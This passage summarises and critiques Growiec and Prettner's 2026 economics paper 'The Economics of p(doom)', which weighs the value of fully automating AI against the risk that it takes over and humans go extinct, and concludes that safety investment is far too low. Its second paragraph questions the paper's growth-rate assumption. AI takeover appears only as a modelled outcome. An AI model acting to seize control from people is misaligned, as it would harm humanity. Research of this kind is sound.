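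In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider AI that can do all economically valuable work. They compare a future in which it serves human interests with futures in which it takes over and people become extinct, immediately or later. They find that even a low probability of extinction justifies large investments in safety, and that the world currently invests far too little. If safety work can't reduce the risk to zero, their planner may prefer not to develop such AI at all. That preference can reverse if people's welfare rises without limit as they get richer, because enough abundance could then outweigh the chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety.

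Growiec and Prettner also treat growth as an input. They expect the growth rate of a fully automated economy to approach the rate at which general-purpose computing hardware accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year, and they use that baseline for the period after full automation. They note that training compute and algorithmic efficiency at the frontier have recently grown much faster. The slower rate suits their question about the value of the resulting economy, but it can't represent a takeoff in which growth accelerates, or show whether safety research would keep up. Their finding that society underinvests in safety therefore supports spending more on it, but doesn't establish how fast AI can safely advance.
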